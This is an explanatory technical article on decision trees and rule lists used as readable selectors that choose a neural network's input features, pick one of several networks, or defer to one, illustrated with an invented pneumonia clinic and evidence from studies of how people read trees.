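# Decision Trees and Rule Lists as Selectors for Neural Networks

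## What a selector is and the three things it can choose

Some machine-learning systems combine a decision tree or rule list that is short enough for a person to read with a model that a person can't read, usually a neural network. The tree or rule list does only part of the predicting, or none of it. It chooses which measurements the network receives, which of several networks is used, or whether a network is used at all. The selector is the model that makes this choice, and the predictor is the model that turns its input into an answer.

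People build these hybrids to have a selector whose rule they can audit before relying on it, to save money by taking fewer measurements, and to improve accuracy. A small tree alone often does worse than a network, but hybrids are based on the idea, described in *Learning Hybrid Interpretable Models* (Ferry, Laberge and Aïvodji, 2023), that some examples are easy to classify. A readable model can handle those and leave the rest to the network.

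### Trees, rule lists and networks

A decision tree sorts an input through a series of tests. Each test sits at a node, starting with the root, and its result determines which branch the input follows, either to another test or to a leaf, which gives the tree's output. Li, Song and colleagues (2022), who surveyed three decades of work on combining trees with neural networks, write the usual test as $x_j > b$, which checks whether feature $j$ is larger than the threshold $b$. This is an axis-aligned split because it uses only one feature. (Oblique trees test weighted sums of features, and soft trees send an input down every branch at once with different weights; both are harder to read.) In an ordinary hard tree, each input follows exactly one path, and that path is also the reason for the output. *TreeNet* (2025) calls this traceability critical in clinics, where practitioners have to trust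 the result.

Software grows a tree from labelled examples, one question at a time. The CART algorithm of 1984 compares the available features and thresholds, picks the question that leaves the labels in the two resulting groups least mixed, and repeats this inside each group. *Partially Interpretable Decision Trees* (Schwartz, Berton and van Erven, 2026) starts from a version that measures the mixture by entropy. If a fraction $m$ of the examples in a leaf are positive, the entropy is $H(m) = -m\log m - (1-m)\log(1-m)$, which is zero when all the examples share a label and largest when they are split evenly between the two labels.

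A rule list is an ordered series of if-then rules in which the first rule that applies determines the output. Any rule list is equivalent to a lopsided decision tree in which each "no" leads to the next rule.

A neural network is made of layers of simple units rather than questions. Each unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs and passes the result through a fixed curve. The weights start out random and are adjusted by gradient descent. The training program runs some examples through the network and measures the error with a loss function. For every weight, it calculates whether a slight increase would raise or lower the loss, then moves the weight a small step in the direction that lowers it, and repeats the process. This works only if small changes in a weight produce small changes in the loss. Moving a tree's threshold from "over 60" to "over 60.1" usually changes nothing, but at some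 value a patient jumps to the other branch. For this reason, Ji, Sun and colleagues (2025) say in *A Comprehensive Survey on Self-Interpretable Neural Networks* that ordinary decision trees cannot operate inside the gradient-based training of a network.

People call a trained network a black box even though anyone with access to it can print out all its weights. Li and colleagues explain that what the network has learned is stored in those weights and offers little insight into its reasoning. The term also fits a large ensemble of trees, because a person can read each tree but can't follow the combined vote of several hundred.

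Researchers disagree about how much of a black box neural networks are. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's interpretability team, which long aimed at a full account of how networks work, has shifted towards research that can help safety work within about 18 months. Others are more hopeful about interpreting individual neurons. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, offers the working hypothesis that researchers can now understand most neurons even in very large models. Even if that is right, knowing what a neuron stands for does not give a nurse a rule to apply by hand, as a short decision tree does.

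### One clinic tree and its three jobs

An input $x = (x_1, \dots, x_d)$ is a list of $d$ features. A selector is a function $s$ that takes $x$, or the part of it already known, and returns a choice $s(x)$. The system's answer $\hat{y}$ then depends on both $x$ and $s(x)$. The selector's job depends on whether $s(x)$ is a set of features, a number identifying a network, or a decision to pass the case on.

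An invented clinic shows the difference. It sees patients with a cough and wants to know which of them have pneumonia. A nurse at the desk records age and temperature, which cost next to nothing, and applies a tree with two questions:

- Is the patient over 60?
  - Yes: the over-60 leaf.
  - No: is the temperature 38 °C or higher?
    - Yes: the fever leaf.
    - No: the no-fever leaf.

Suppose that out of every 100 patients, 25 reach the over-60 leaf, 15 the fever leaf and 60 the no-fever leaf. All three jobs use the same questions and differ only in the outputs at the leaves.

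| Leaf | Job 1: panel to read | Job 2: network that answers | Job 3: who answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 60 | X-ray | Network for older patients | Network (the tree defers) |
| Fever | X-ray | Network for younger patients with fever | Network (the tree defers) |
| No fever | Blood panel | Network for younger patients without fever | The tree: "no pneumonia" |

In the first job, the selector chooses which features the network receives. The set of chosen features, $s(x)$, is called the panel, and the answer is $\hat{y} = f(x_{s(x)})$, where $f$ is the predictor and $x_{s(x)}$ contains only the values of those features. For example, a 72-year-old gets a chest X-ray at any temperature, while a 30-year-old at 36.8 °C gets a blood test and no X-ray. The tree has to make this choice from age and temperature alone, because the other measurements have not been taken yet.

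Huang, Dinh and Oliva (2025), in *Information Templates*, study a step-by-step form of this problem, which researchers call active feature acquisition: a policy buys one feature, looks at its value, and then either buys another or stops and lets the predictor answer. Their own medical illustration has some patients going for lab tests and X-rays while others get an EEG, a recording of the brain's electrical activity. They score a panel $S$ for a patient with true label $y$ by

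$$\text{loss}\big(f(x_S),\, y\big) + \lambda \sum_{j \in S} c(j),$$

where $c(j)$ is the cost of feature $j$ and $\lambda$ sets how much accuracy a unit of cost is worth. If an X-ray costs the clinic 10 units and a blood panel 2, the tree spends 520 units on 100 patients, against 1,200 for giving everybody both. Whether the saving is worthwhile depends on the loss term, which the tree's reader cannot see. What the reader does know about the 30-year-old is that no X-ray influenced the answer. How the network weighed the blood values stays hidden.

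The second job is routing. The clinic now has the same full record for every patient and three networks, each trained on a different group of patients. The selector returns a whole number $k$ from 1 to $m$ (here $m = 3$), and the answer is $\hat{y} = f_k(x)$. The tree sends the 72-year-old's record to the network trained on older patients.

The predictors need not all be networks. *Policy Trees for Prediction* (Bertsimas and Peroni, 2024) describes a hypothetical hurricane service with four models: a logistic regression, a set of boosted trees, a neural network that reads satellite images, and a physics simulator. A tree uses wind speed, pressure and distance to land to pick one model or an average of several. When the wind is low and the storm is close to land, it picks the regression, which is readable. If the wind is high, the pressure is low and the image network gives a probability between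 0.1 and 0.9, the tree rejects the case and no model answers. A forecaster can follow that last test, but it relies on a black box's output, and the tree does not explain why the image network was unsure.

In the third job the selector decides whether to use the network at all. Now the tree can give final answers itself. For a yes-or-no question $s(x)$ is 0, 1 or $\bot$, a symbol that Schwartz and colleagues use for "defer", and with $b$ for the black box the combined system is

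$$\hat{y} = \begin{cases} s(x) & \text{if } s(x) \in \{0, 1\} \\ b(x) & \text{if } s(x) = \bot. \end{cases}$$

The clinic's tree predicts "no pneumonia" for everyone in the no-fever leaf and defers on the rest. Its coverage, the share of inputs that the readable model classifies, is 60%. Ferry and colleagues call coverage "transparency". They also define the region where the readable model applies separately from the model itself, whereas the clinic's tree provides both.

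Suppose 3 of the 60 patients without fever do have pneumonia, and the network gets 4 of the other 40 wrong. The hybrid then makes 7 errors per 100 patients. If the network would get only 2 of the 60 wrong, using it for everybody would result in 6 errors, so the readable answers add one error per 100 patients.

Deferral resembles the older ideas of learning to reject, in which a model may decline to predict for a fixed penalty, and learning to defer, in which it may pass a case to a human expert. Schwartz and colleagues point out that both aim to reduce mistakes on uncertain cases without requiring the model to be readable, whereas in their hybrids a readable model also decides when to defer. They want explanations to be sufficient, meaning that inputs with the same explanation get the same prediction. The no-fever leaf meets this standard in the third job because every patient who reaches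 it gets the prediction "no pneumonia". No leaf in the first two jobs meets it, because two patients can both go to X-ray, or both go to the network for older patients, and get opposite predictions.

### Systems that look similar

Some other combinations of trees and networks are easy to mistake for selectors. In a neural-backed decision tree, the network runs first and the tree second, the reverse of a selector. *NBDT* (Wan, Dunlap and colleagues, 2020) replaces the final layer of an image classifier, which turns computed features into a score for each class, with a tree. Each leaf is a class and keeps that class's weights from the old layer. A clustering procedure pairs up classes with similar weights, then pairs up the pairs, until everything joins at a root. Each inner node receives the average of the weights below it.

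To classify an image, the system compares the image's features with the weights of each node's children and converts the comparisons into probabilities. It then multiplies the probabilities along each path and picks the leaf with the highest product. Confident choices lower in the tree can therefore outweigh a doubtful one near the root.

The tree versions of two networks were about as accurate as the originals. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, one scored 76.60%, against 77.23% for the original network. On CIFAR100, which has 100 classes of small images, the other scored 77.09%, against 75.92% for the original, while a conventional tree using the same network's features scored 64.45%.

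The tree gives a reader a sequence of coarse decisions, such as animal or vehicle first and the kind of animal later. Wan and colleagues name these decisions afterwards by looking up the nearest shared ancestor of the classes below each node in WordNet, a hierarchy of nouns. They concede that WordNet has no entry for some groupings, such as fish and boats, which are grouped because both appear in water. They tested whether the names fit by showing the system images of classes it had never seen, such as a turtle at the animal-or-vehicle node. The tree placed these images in the right group more often than the original network did, by up to 16 percentage points, which is decent support for the names at the nodes they tried. But the tree chooses neither the evidence nor the network, because every test is still a weighted sum of features that the network computed, and every image passes through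 all the earlier layers first.

A tree can also approximate a network that has already been trained. The best-known early method is TREPAN, from the mid-1990s. As Li and colleagues describe it, the algorithm labels examples with the network's predictions, generates more examples when there is too little data, and grows a tree by choosing the splits that most improve fidelity, the percentage of test examples on which the tree and network agree. Training a simple model to copy a complex one is a form of distillation. The copy is approximate, as *Editable XAI* (2026) notes, but a tree can be converted exactly into an equivalent network.

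If the clinic fitted such a tree to its network and reached 95% fidelity, the tree's answer would differ from the network's for 5 patients in 100, and a reader of the tree could not tell which 5. The clinic could discard this tree without changing any patient's result, but the system would not work without a selector. A tree distilled from another model can still be a selector. Huang and colleagues distil a more complicated acquisition policy into a tree with explicit "acquire if" rules, and that tree then chooses the features itself.

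The closest related method, *Hide&Seek* (Ellinson, Afshar and Cripps, 2026), does the first of the three jobs, choosing features, but uses a neural network instead of rules. For each input, this network, Hide, gives every feature a number $m_j$ between 0 and 1. A second network, Seek, makes the prediction. In place of each feature it receives $m_j x_j + (1 - m_j)\hat{x}_j$, where $\hat{x}_j$ is a random draw from that feature's usual values. A feature with $m_j$ near 1 is almost unchanged, and one with $m_j$ near 0 is almost entirely replaced by the random draw. Because no step involves an abrupt choice, gradient descent can train both networks together, which it could not do if a hard tree chose the features.

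In the clinic, such a system could show that it let one patient's blood values through but not the X-ray. It could not show in advance which patients would be treated this way, because Hide's weights determine the choice. A mixture of experts resembles routing in the same way. Its gate, now usually a neural network, distributes inputs among several models. Bertsimas and Peroni object that a practitioner cannot learn from these gates why a certain model was selected.

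## When a selector counts as transparent

A two-question tree and a neural gate could make the same choice for every patient, and most people would call only the tree transparent. The word covers several properties, and a selector can have some of them without the others. A transparent selector meets four conditions:

1. A person who has the input and the rule can work out the choice $s(x)$ by hand. Researchers call this simulatability.
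2. The rule tests quantities that mean something to its reader, such as age or temperature.
3. The rule is small enough for a reader to take in as a whole.
4. The rule that the reader sees is the rule that the computer runs.

The clinic's tree meets all four conditions. The first and third matter to different readers. A nurse with one patient needs only that patient's path through the tree, but an auditor checking whether the tree ever denies an X-ray to someone over 80 needs all the paths.

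*ReShap* (2026) has examples that meet some conditions and fail others. It fits a decision tree to the moves of networks that learned to play video games by trial and error. In Ms. Pac-Man, one path checks that feature 13 is above 0.81, feature 7 is at most 1.97 and feature 11 is at most 20.08, and ends at action 7. Anyone can follow that path, but the features are 16 numbers that a network computed from the screen. *ReShap* leaves working out what they mean to future work, so the tree fails the second condition.

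In another of the games, the player lands a spacecraft, and the features are physical quantities such as velocity, angle and leg contact. The second condition holds there, and the fourth depends on how people use the tree. For one of the networks, the tree picks the same action in 78.0% of states. If people show the tree but let the network fly the craft, the rule they show gives a different action from the network's in the other 22%. Using the tree to fly the craft removes the mismatch, but this tree's score was only 45.6% of the network's. A logistic regression agreed with the network less often, in 73.0% of states, but its score was 198.4% of the network's, so agreement with a network is a weak guide to how well a readable replacement will perform.

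### Five hard cases

| Selector | Traceable by hand | Tests mean something | Small enough to take in | Shown rule is the rule that runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft tree that averages all paths | No | Sometimes | No | Only if the reader sees every node |
| Tree with a neural network at each node | No | No | No | Not if the reader sees only names for the branches |
| Oblique split over many features | With a calculator | Each feature does, the sum often doesn't | No | Yes |
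| Hard tree with several hundred leaves | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Shallow tree over detected concepts | Yes, once the concepts are known | Yes, if the detector is right | Depends on the number of leaves | Yes, from the concepts onward |

The best-known soft tree comes from Frosst and Hinton (2017), in *Distilling a Neural Network Into a Soft Decision Tree*. Each inner node $i$ has a list of weights $w_i$, which they call a filter, and a constant $b_i$. The probability of taking the right-hand branch is

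$$p_i(x) = \sigma\big(\beta\,(x \cdot w_i + b_i)\big),$$

where $\sigma$ is a curve that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ controls how sharp the choice is. Multiplying the probabilities along a path gives the weight $P^\ell(x)$ of leaf $\ell$. Each leaf holds a fixed set of class probabilities $Q^\ell$, and the averaged answer is $\sum_\ell P^\ell(x)\,Q^\ell$. Because every step is smooth, gradient descent can train the tree.

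Frosst and Hinton used a tree of depth 8 to classify handwritten digits. Its 255 inner nodes each have a weight for each of the 784 pixels, so about 200,000 weights affect each averaged answer, too many for anyone to trace. Kairgeldin and Carreira-Perpiñán, in *Neurosymbolic models based on hybrids of convolutional neural networks and decision trees*, call soft trees black boxes for this reason.

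Frosst and Hinton found that averaging over all the leaves was only marginally more accurate than using the single leaf with the largest weight, so they reported results for the single leaf. The explanation is then the eight filters on the path to that leaf. Some filters can be read as pictures. At one node of a smaller tree, where only 3s and 8s are left, the filter detects ink in the two places that would close a 3 into an 8. The larger tree scored 96.76%, against 99.21% for the network used to help train it.

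Even the single path to the leaf with the highest weight may not explain why that leaf was chosen. Suppose the root sends an input left with probability 0.6, and the node on the left splits it evenly, so each leaf there has weight 0.3. If the node on the right gives one of its leaves a probability of 0.9, that leaf has the highest weight, 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36, although the root gave the right side the lower probability. To see why it was chosen, a reader has to look at nodes that are not on the path. A large $\beta$ makes this rare by pushing the probabilities towards 0 and 1. Replacing each curve with a hard yes or no prevents it, but Kairgeldin and Carreira-Perpiñán report that this lowers accuracy considerably and gives a worse tree than training a hard one directly. A soft tree that averages its leaves is not transparent, while a hardened one is an oblique tree, whose transparency depends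 on how many features each split uses.

*Adaptive Neural Trees* (Tanno, Arulkumaran and colleagues, 2019) puts a small neural network, called a "router", at each node. In one version for handwritten digits, each router uses a layer of 40 image filters and two further layers to compute the probability of going left. The branches also contain network layers, so routers lower down receive the output of those layers instead of the original image. In whichever of the two modes needs less computation, each input follows the more probable direction at every router and so takes a single path, as in a hard tree.

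The result looks like a decision tree when drawn, but this selector is not transparent, because each of its questions is itself a small black box. No reader could work out by hand which way an image will go. Tanno and colleagues found that some branches had separated natural from man-made objects. That describes where most images went, but a reader couldn't use it to predict where a photograph of a scarecrow would go.

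An oblique split is easier to judge because people have been tested on one. A logistic regression that answers "yes" above one half is a single oblique split, since it compares a weighted sum with a threshold. *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models* (Slack, Friedler and colleagues, 2019) reports an online experiment in which 930 people filled in a worksheet for such a model with at most five features. Of these, 592 (64%) got the right output, compared with 717 (77%) for a whole decision tree. People also had to calculate the logistic curve, which a bare split doesn't need, so the gap probably overstates the difficulty of an oblique split a little.

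Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, compared weighted sums of two and eight features. People who saw all eight weights were worse at guessing the model's output than people who saw no weights. Even if a reader can do the arithmetic, a split that adds up age, temperature and blood values lets a high temperature make up for a low age, so the path no longer gives a single reason for the choice. Kairgeldin and Carreira-Perpiñán reduce this problem by penalizing each weight during training, which drives many weights to exactly zero. An oblique split over two or three familiar features can count as transparent, but on this evidence one over eight features does not.

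A hard tree with several hundred leaves is transparent to someone who asks about one input, but an auditor needs software to search its leaves. A balanced tree with 256 leaves has only eight tests on each path, so a nurse could follow any path, but nobody could keep the whole tree in mind. Less balanced trees also have long paths. *Improving the Validity of Decision Trees as Explanations* (2023) compared trees limited to depth 4 with trees allowed to reach depth 20. The deeper trees were less accurate, and their explanations were much longer than the five to nine items suggested as the limit of human understanding. *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (2025) cites Zachary Lipton's argument that a deep tree can be harder to read than a compact neural network.

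The last case is a tree whose questions are in plain language but the answers to them come from a network. Schwartz and colleagues built one to identify 200 species of birds. A network takes a photograph and marks each of 112 concepts that people can understand as present or absent. The tree then uses these marks to name the species or passes the photograph to a second network that works from the pixels. When the tree classified 57% of the photographs, the system was as accurate as an earlier design that used a network of about 60,000 parameters in place of the tree. The tree is only eight levels deep, but it needed that depth to fit one leaf per species, and it may have up to 256 leaves.

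This tree is transparent from the concepts onward, because a reader can follow each step from the concepts to the species. The step from photograph to concepts is hidden, so if the network wrongly marks a wing as red, the tree can lead to the wrong species even when the reader follows it correctly. The reader can check that mark by looking at the photograph, though, which isn't possible with feature 13 in Ms. Pac-Man.

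### Sufficient explanations

A transparent selector lets a reader follow the choice $s(x)$. Whether the reader can also follow the answer $\hat{y}$ is a separate question, and it turns on the standard of sufficiency, which Schwartz and colleagues credit to a 2024 paper by Frost and colleagues. In symbols, with $e(x)$ for the explanation that the system gives for input $x$, the standard requires that, for all inputs $x$ and $x'$,

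$$e(x) = e(x') \;\Rightarrow\; \hat{y}(x) = \hat{y}(x').$$

Every path through a hard tree is a sufficient explanation of $s(x)$, but only a path that ends in an answer is also a sufficient explanation of $\hat{y}$. The clinic's no-fever path ends in an answer, so it meets the standard in the third job. A path that ends in "ask the network" determines only that the network is used, and the network can still produce different answers for patients who share that path.

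A sufficient explanation is useful when many inputs share it, as the 60 patients in the no-fever leaf do. Adding the patient's full record to the explanation would make the deferred cases meet the condition, but only because hardly any two patients have identical records.

An explanation can be sufficient even when the answer is wrong. The three patients in that leaf who do have pneumonia get the same explanation and answer as the other 57, but the answer is wrong for those three. Sufficiency is still a stronger guarantee than popular tools such as LIME and SHAP offer, since they explain a black box by approximating it with a simple model near one input. Schwartz and colleagues object that users typically don't know how accurate the approximation is or how far from that input it holds.

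### How well people read trees and rules

The conditions for transparency assume that people can use a readable rule. Experiments mostly support this for small rules. In *How Simple Can It Get?* (2026), participants read short rules about loans and online fraud and correctly identified how a given condition in a rule affected the prediction in 92–100% of their responses. The finance and risk professionals among them preferred a rule that states the direction of each effect in 57% of assessments, while the AI researchers preferred a points system in 72%.

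Piltaver, Luštrek and colleagues (2016), in *What makes classification trees comprehensible?*, asked 69 data-mining experts, computing students and other IT specialists about trees with 3 to 11 leaves. Experts classified a single example correctly 99% of the time, in a median of 13 seconds. Answers deeper in the tree usually took longer to find, but people got them right just as often. Discovering something about unusual examples, which involved more of the tree, was much harder. Experts were right 89% of the time and students 64%.

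The same participants rated how hard each tree was to understand. These ratings had a correlation of 0.97 with the number of leaves and 0.57 with depth. Participants also found trees with meaningful feature and class names easier than trees with random names, which supports the second condition. Leaf count is a reasonable measure of readability for trees of this size. *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (2026) uses it to measure its own trees, but warns that only controlled user studies can confirm that pruning helps readers.

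Larger trees do cause people to make mistakes. Slack and colleagues recruited 1,000 people online and kept the 930 who passed a simple arithmetic check and said they had really tried. Each person worked through a tree, a logistic regression and a neural network with three hidden units. The features had names like "a" and "b", so no one could guess from experience. After finding the output for one input, participants said what the output would be if one feature changed slightly. This is like a patient asking whether a slightly higher temperature would have led to an X-ray.

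| Model | Correct on the original input | Correct after a small change | Correct on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 717 (77%) | 719 (77%) | 594 (64%) |
| Logistic regression | 592 (64%) | 579 (62%) | 425 (46%) |
| Neural network | 556 (60%) | 499 (54%) | 337 (36%) |

Guessing would give about 50% on either question, so people did no better than chance at predicting how a small change would affect the network. For trees, accuracy fell as the number of operations on the path grew. In an example from Slack and colleagues, reaching a leaf takes 17 operations at depth 5 and 32 at depth 10. Even with trees, more than a third of the participants got at least one of the two questions wrong, which is a lot for a model that people often treat as self-explanatory.

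The number of rules also doesn't fully account for how much they slow readers down. In *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (2019), people applied rule sets that recommended food or medicine for imaginary aliens. The study recruited 900 people and analysed the 367 who did well enough on practice questions. Longer rule sets added around 10 seconds to a response, and new concepts that people had to learn added around 20. People were also slower when a concept had its own name and definition than when the rule spelled it out each time. According to Slack and colleagues, the added complexity had no significant effect on accuracy, but that may be partly because the study excluded the people most likely to make mistakes.

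Trees don't suit every reader. In *Natural Language Specification of Reinforcement Learning Policies through Differentiable Decision Trees* (2021), 231 online participants predicted a software agent's behavior better with a tree than with a written description, but they rated one version of the description as more useful. Participants with little computing experience predicted better with that version than with the tree. A clinic that gives its nurses a tree diagram should test whether the same rule written in sentences works better.

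### Whether readability helps people catch errors

The main practical reason to make a rule readable is that someone might notice when it goes wrong. The largest study of this question found that readability could make errors harder to notice. In four experiments, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues asked 3,800 people to estimate apartment prices with the help of a model. Everyone got the same predictions, but only some saw the model's weights. People who saw the weights of a two-feature model were best at guessing what it would predict.

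Participants then saw an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added \$350,000 for each bathroom and priced the apartment far too high. People who could see the weights corrected this mistake less than people who couldn't. The same thing happened when prices were scaled down to typical American levels. In the last experiment, some participants also saw a note that the apartment was unusual, and the difference almost disappeared. The visible weights had probably distracted people from the apartment itself. In the third experiment, people made their own estimates before they saw the model, and those who saw the weights corrected its mistakes better than before.

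*Understanding the Effect of Algorithm Transparency of Model Explanations* (2024) reports similar evidence from a different task. Participants judged whether a program had correctly turned a question into a database query. They recognised 70.16% of the correct queries but were significantly worse at spotting the wrong ones. Those who saw only the program's confidence score, with no explanation of how it worked, were more cautious and caught more of the errors.

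Neither experiment used decision trees, and participants in both judged a final answer. A person checking a selector judges its choice, such as whether a patient should have had an X-ray. That may be easier for a doctor, who already has views on when to order an X-ray, than pricing an apartment is for a member of the public. But the results count against assuming that people will find a selector's mistakes just because they can read it. A clinic would do better to have staff decide on a test before they see the tree's choice, and to flag unusual patients.

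### From a readable selector to an interpretable system

People who build these hybrids sometimes want to say that a readable selector makes the whole system interpretable. Spelled out, the argument is:

1. A person can follow how the selector reaches its choice $s(x)$.
2. The system's answer depends on $s(x)$.
3. If an answer depends on a choice that a person can follow, the person can follow how the system reached the answer.
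4. Therefore, a person can follow how the system reached its answer.

For the clinic's tree, the first two premises are true. The third is false, because an answer can depend on a choice without being determined by it. Suppose the clinic replaces its network for patients over 60 with one that always gives the opposite answer. The tree and every patient's path through it stay the same, but every answer for those patients changes, so the tree and the paths can't explain the answers.

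The argument works if the second premise is that $s(x)$ fixes the answer, but then the premise is true only for some inputs. In the clinic's deferral system, it is true for the 60 in 100 patients whose cases the tree answers itself. In the systems that choose a panel or a network, it is true for no input. A tree that deferred on every input would be readable but would explain none of the answers. Routing can explain more answers if some of the predictors are readable too. When Bertsimas and Peroni's hurricane tree picks the logistic regression, a forecaster can follow the tree and then the regression, even though the tree alone does not fix the forecast.

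The first premise is the weak point for the bird tree. Whenever the tree outputs a species, the path determines which one, but a person can follow that path only from the detected concepts, not from the photograph. Much of the classification happens in the network, before the tree's first split.

A readable selector lets the clinic say which patients get an X-ray, which network to examine after a mistake, and which patients get an answer that no one can explain. But the clinic can't conclude that the blood values alone produced the answer for the 30-year-old who had no X-ray, because the choice of a blood panel may itself give the network information about the diagnosis, a problem known as label encoding.

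## Trees that choose which inputs the network reads

The clinic's tree picks a panel after testing age and temperature, which cost almost nothing to measure. For many selectors, no measurement is free, not even those used to decide what else to measure. Active feature acquisition addresses this problem with a policy that acquires features one at a time.

*A Survey on Active Feature Acquisition Strategies* (Aronsson, Rahbar and Haghir Chehreghani, 2025) gives the usual objective, which is to find the policy and predictor that minimize the panel score from earlier, loss plus $\lambda$ times the cost of the features read, averaged over all cases. If the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, and $\lambda$ is 0.01, the clinic's X-ray, at 10 units, adds 0.1 to the score. The X-ray is therefore worth ordering only for patients for whom it lowers the chance of a wrong answer by more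 than ten percentage points.

Some methods instead cap what the policy may spend on each case. A cap is easier to explain to a budget holder, but it wastes money. Aronsson and Haghir Chehreghani (2026), in *Non-Myopic Active Feature Acquisition via Pathwise Policy Gradients*, trained one policy with and without a cap on a synthetic dataset. With a price on features and no cap, it reached 94.5% accuracy at an average cost of 4.61. With caps of 4 and 5, it reached 75.9% and 86.5%. Without a cap, the policy could spend less on easy cases and more on hard ones.

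The predictor has to work with any subset of the features. Usually it receives zeros in place of the missing values, plus a list that marks which values are real. Most methods need training records in which every feature is present, because otherwise they can't tell what acquiring a different feature would have led to. A clinic that has always X-rayed only selected patients may not have such records.

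Aronsson and colleagues point out that any decision tree is already an acquisition policy, because it uses only the features on the path that an input takes. For example, the clinic's tree never uses a 72-year-old's temperature. By around 1990, researchers were adapting tree-growing algorithms to account for the cost of measurements. Those trees also gave the final answer, whereas in this section a separate predictor gives it.

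Choosing features for each case saves money only if the selector doesn't need all of them as input. In Wang and Bilgic (2023), *Context-Aware Feature Selection and Classification*, a neural selector takes every feature as input, then picks the ones a second network uses. Wang and Bilgic compare this to a loan officer who skims a whole application before concentrating on a few items. Selecting features this way can give the officer a shorter explanation to read, but the applicant still has to supply all the information.

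### Why buying the best next feature can fail

The simplest policy is greedy and acquires whichever feature helps most at the next step. A footnote in Valancius, Lennon and Oliva (2023), *Acquisition Conditioned Oracle for Nongreedy Active Feature Acquisition*, gives a useful test case with $d-1$ independent features and one "guiding" feature, whose value determines which of the others decides the answer. To be accurate, a method that reads the same features for every input needs all $d$ of them, while an adaptive method needs only the guiding feature and the one it points to.

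Valancius and colleagues use the example to argue against fixed feature sets, but it also shows a problem with acquiring features greedily. The guiding feature carries no information about the answer by itself. Aronsson and Haghir Chehreghani explain that a policy looking one step ahead therefore assigns no value to acquiring it.

Suppose every patient at the clinic has been exposed to one of three equally common germs, and half of the patients are ill. The clinic has one test per germ. The test for the patient's own germ always shows correctly whether the patient is ill, while the other two give random results. Each test adds 0.15 to the score, and so does finding out which germ the patient was exposed to.

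| Plan | Chance of a wrong answer | Purchases | Score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy nothing | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Identify the germ only | 0.50 | 1 | 0.65 |
| One test | 0.33 | 1 | 0.48 |
| Identify the germ and run one test chosen in advance | 0.33 | 2 | 0.63 |
| Buy everything | 0 | 4 | 0.60 |
| Identify the germ, then run the matching test | 0 | 2 | 0.30 |

A greedy policy first orders the only test that improves the score by itself. After that, no single test reduces the chance of error, so the policy stops and is wrong about a third of the patients. The best plan orders only one more test than the greedy policy and makes no mistakes.

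Valancius and colleagues propose the acquisition conditioned oracle as an alternative to greedy feature acquisition. For each set of features not yet acquired, the oracle adds the acquisition cost to an estimate of the loss, which it computes from the training cases most similar to the current one on the features already acquired. It then acquires one feature from the set with the lowest total and repeats the process. This finds pairs of features that are informative only together, which a greedy policy misses.

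But the oracle scores each set as if it had to commit to the whole set at once. It would compare only the first five plans in the table, leaving out the sixth, in which the second test depends on the result of the first. So in this example it would also run one test and stop. Schütz, Wu and colleagues (2025) report the same limitation in *AFABench* on CUBE-NM, a synthetic dataset they built, where the oracle never acquires the guiding feature first.

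In CUBE-NM, the guiding feature identifies which of $n$ blocks of ten features contains the information about the answer. Schütz and colleagues proved that, without noise and with equal feature costs, a greedy policy must acquire $13(2n+1)/16$ features on average to get every answer right, or 8.94 with five blocks. The best policy needs an average of 3.25 for any $n \geq 2$.

The better policy is hard to find in practice. Schütz and colleagues plotted which features four methods acquired on the five-block version. Only one method, trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards), learned to acquire the guiding feature consistently, and even that one didn't always acquire it first. An approximate version of the oracle still beat the greedy methods without acquiring that feature.

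Real data seem to have less of this structure. Aronsson and Haghir Chehreghani trained a neural policy that accounts for the whole sequence of purchases, and scored each method by the area under its performance-cost curve. On four synthetic datasets where features have delayed value, their policy scored 0.894, against 0.664 for the best greedy method. On eight real datasets, the scores were 0.705 and 0.682, and with a cap on spending they were 0.689 and 0.686.

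On real data, the gains were clearest on two medical datasets, one of records used to predict mortality and one on breast cancer. In both, the policy used screening measurements that predicted nothing by themselves to decide which laboratory or molecular tests to order. A clinic should therefore check for such guiding features before choosing a greedy policy, but it shouldn't assume that planning ahead will help much.

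### A small library of feature sets

All of those policies are hard to read, partly because they have so many possible choices. Twenty features can form more than a million different sets. The method of Huang and colleagues, called TAFA for template-based active feature acquisition, restricts the policy to a small library of sets, or templates. It judges a library $\mathcal{B}$ by the score of the best template for each case, averaged over all cases:

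$$g(\mathcal{B}) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{S \in \mathcal{B}} \Big(\text{loss}\big(f(x_S),\, y\big) + \lambda \sum_{j \in S} c(j)\Big)\Big].$$

A library does well on this measure if, for nearly every training case, at least one template is cheap and leads to a good answer. Picking the best template for each case requires the true label, which is known only for the training data. So $g$ measures how well the library could do if the best template were always chosen, and an actual policy will do worse.

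The search starts with random sets, computes the loss and cost of each one on every training case, and picks the set with the best average. It then keeps adding whichever set most improves the average of the best scores, until the library is full. For the next round, it keeps the chosen templates and adds copies with some features randomly dropped, along with some new random sets. On a personality questionnaire, the library changed a lot in the early rounds and then settled quickly. Huang and colleagues can also refine the templates by gradient descent with a smooth approximation, the Gumbel relaxation, but their readable policy uses the templates from the search alone.

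Adding a template to a large library helps no more than adding it to a smaller library contained in it. Under further conditions, this property guarantees that adding the best template at each step achieves at least 63% of the best possible value. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that many practical losses and costs don't meet those conditions, so the main evidence for the search is that it works in their experiments.

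The policy estimates the loss for each template in the library from similar training cases and adds the acquisition cost of the template's missing features. It picks the template with the lowest total, acquires that template's lowest-cost missing feature, then compares all the templates again. Because each template is a fixed set, these comparisons have the same blind spot as the oracle. However, TAFA acquires the same first feature for every case, and the designer can choose it. If the clinic already knows that the type of germ is a guiding feature, it can start with that.

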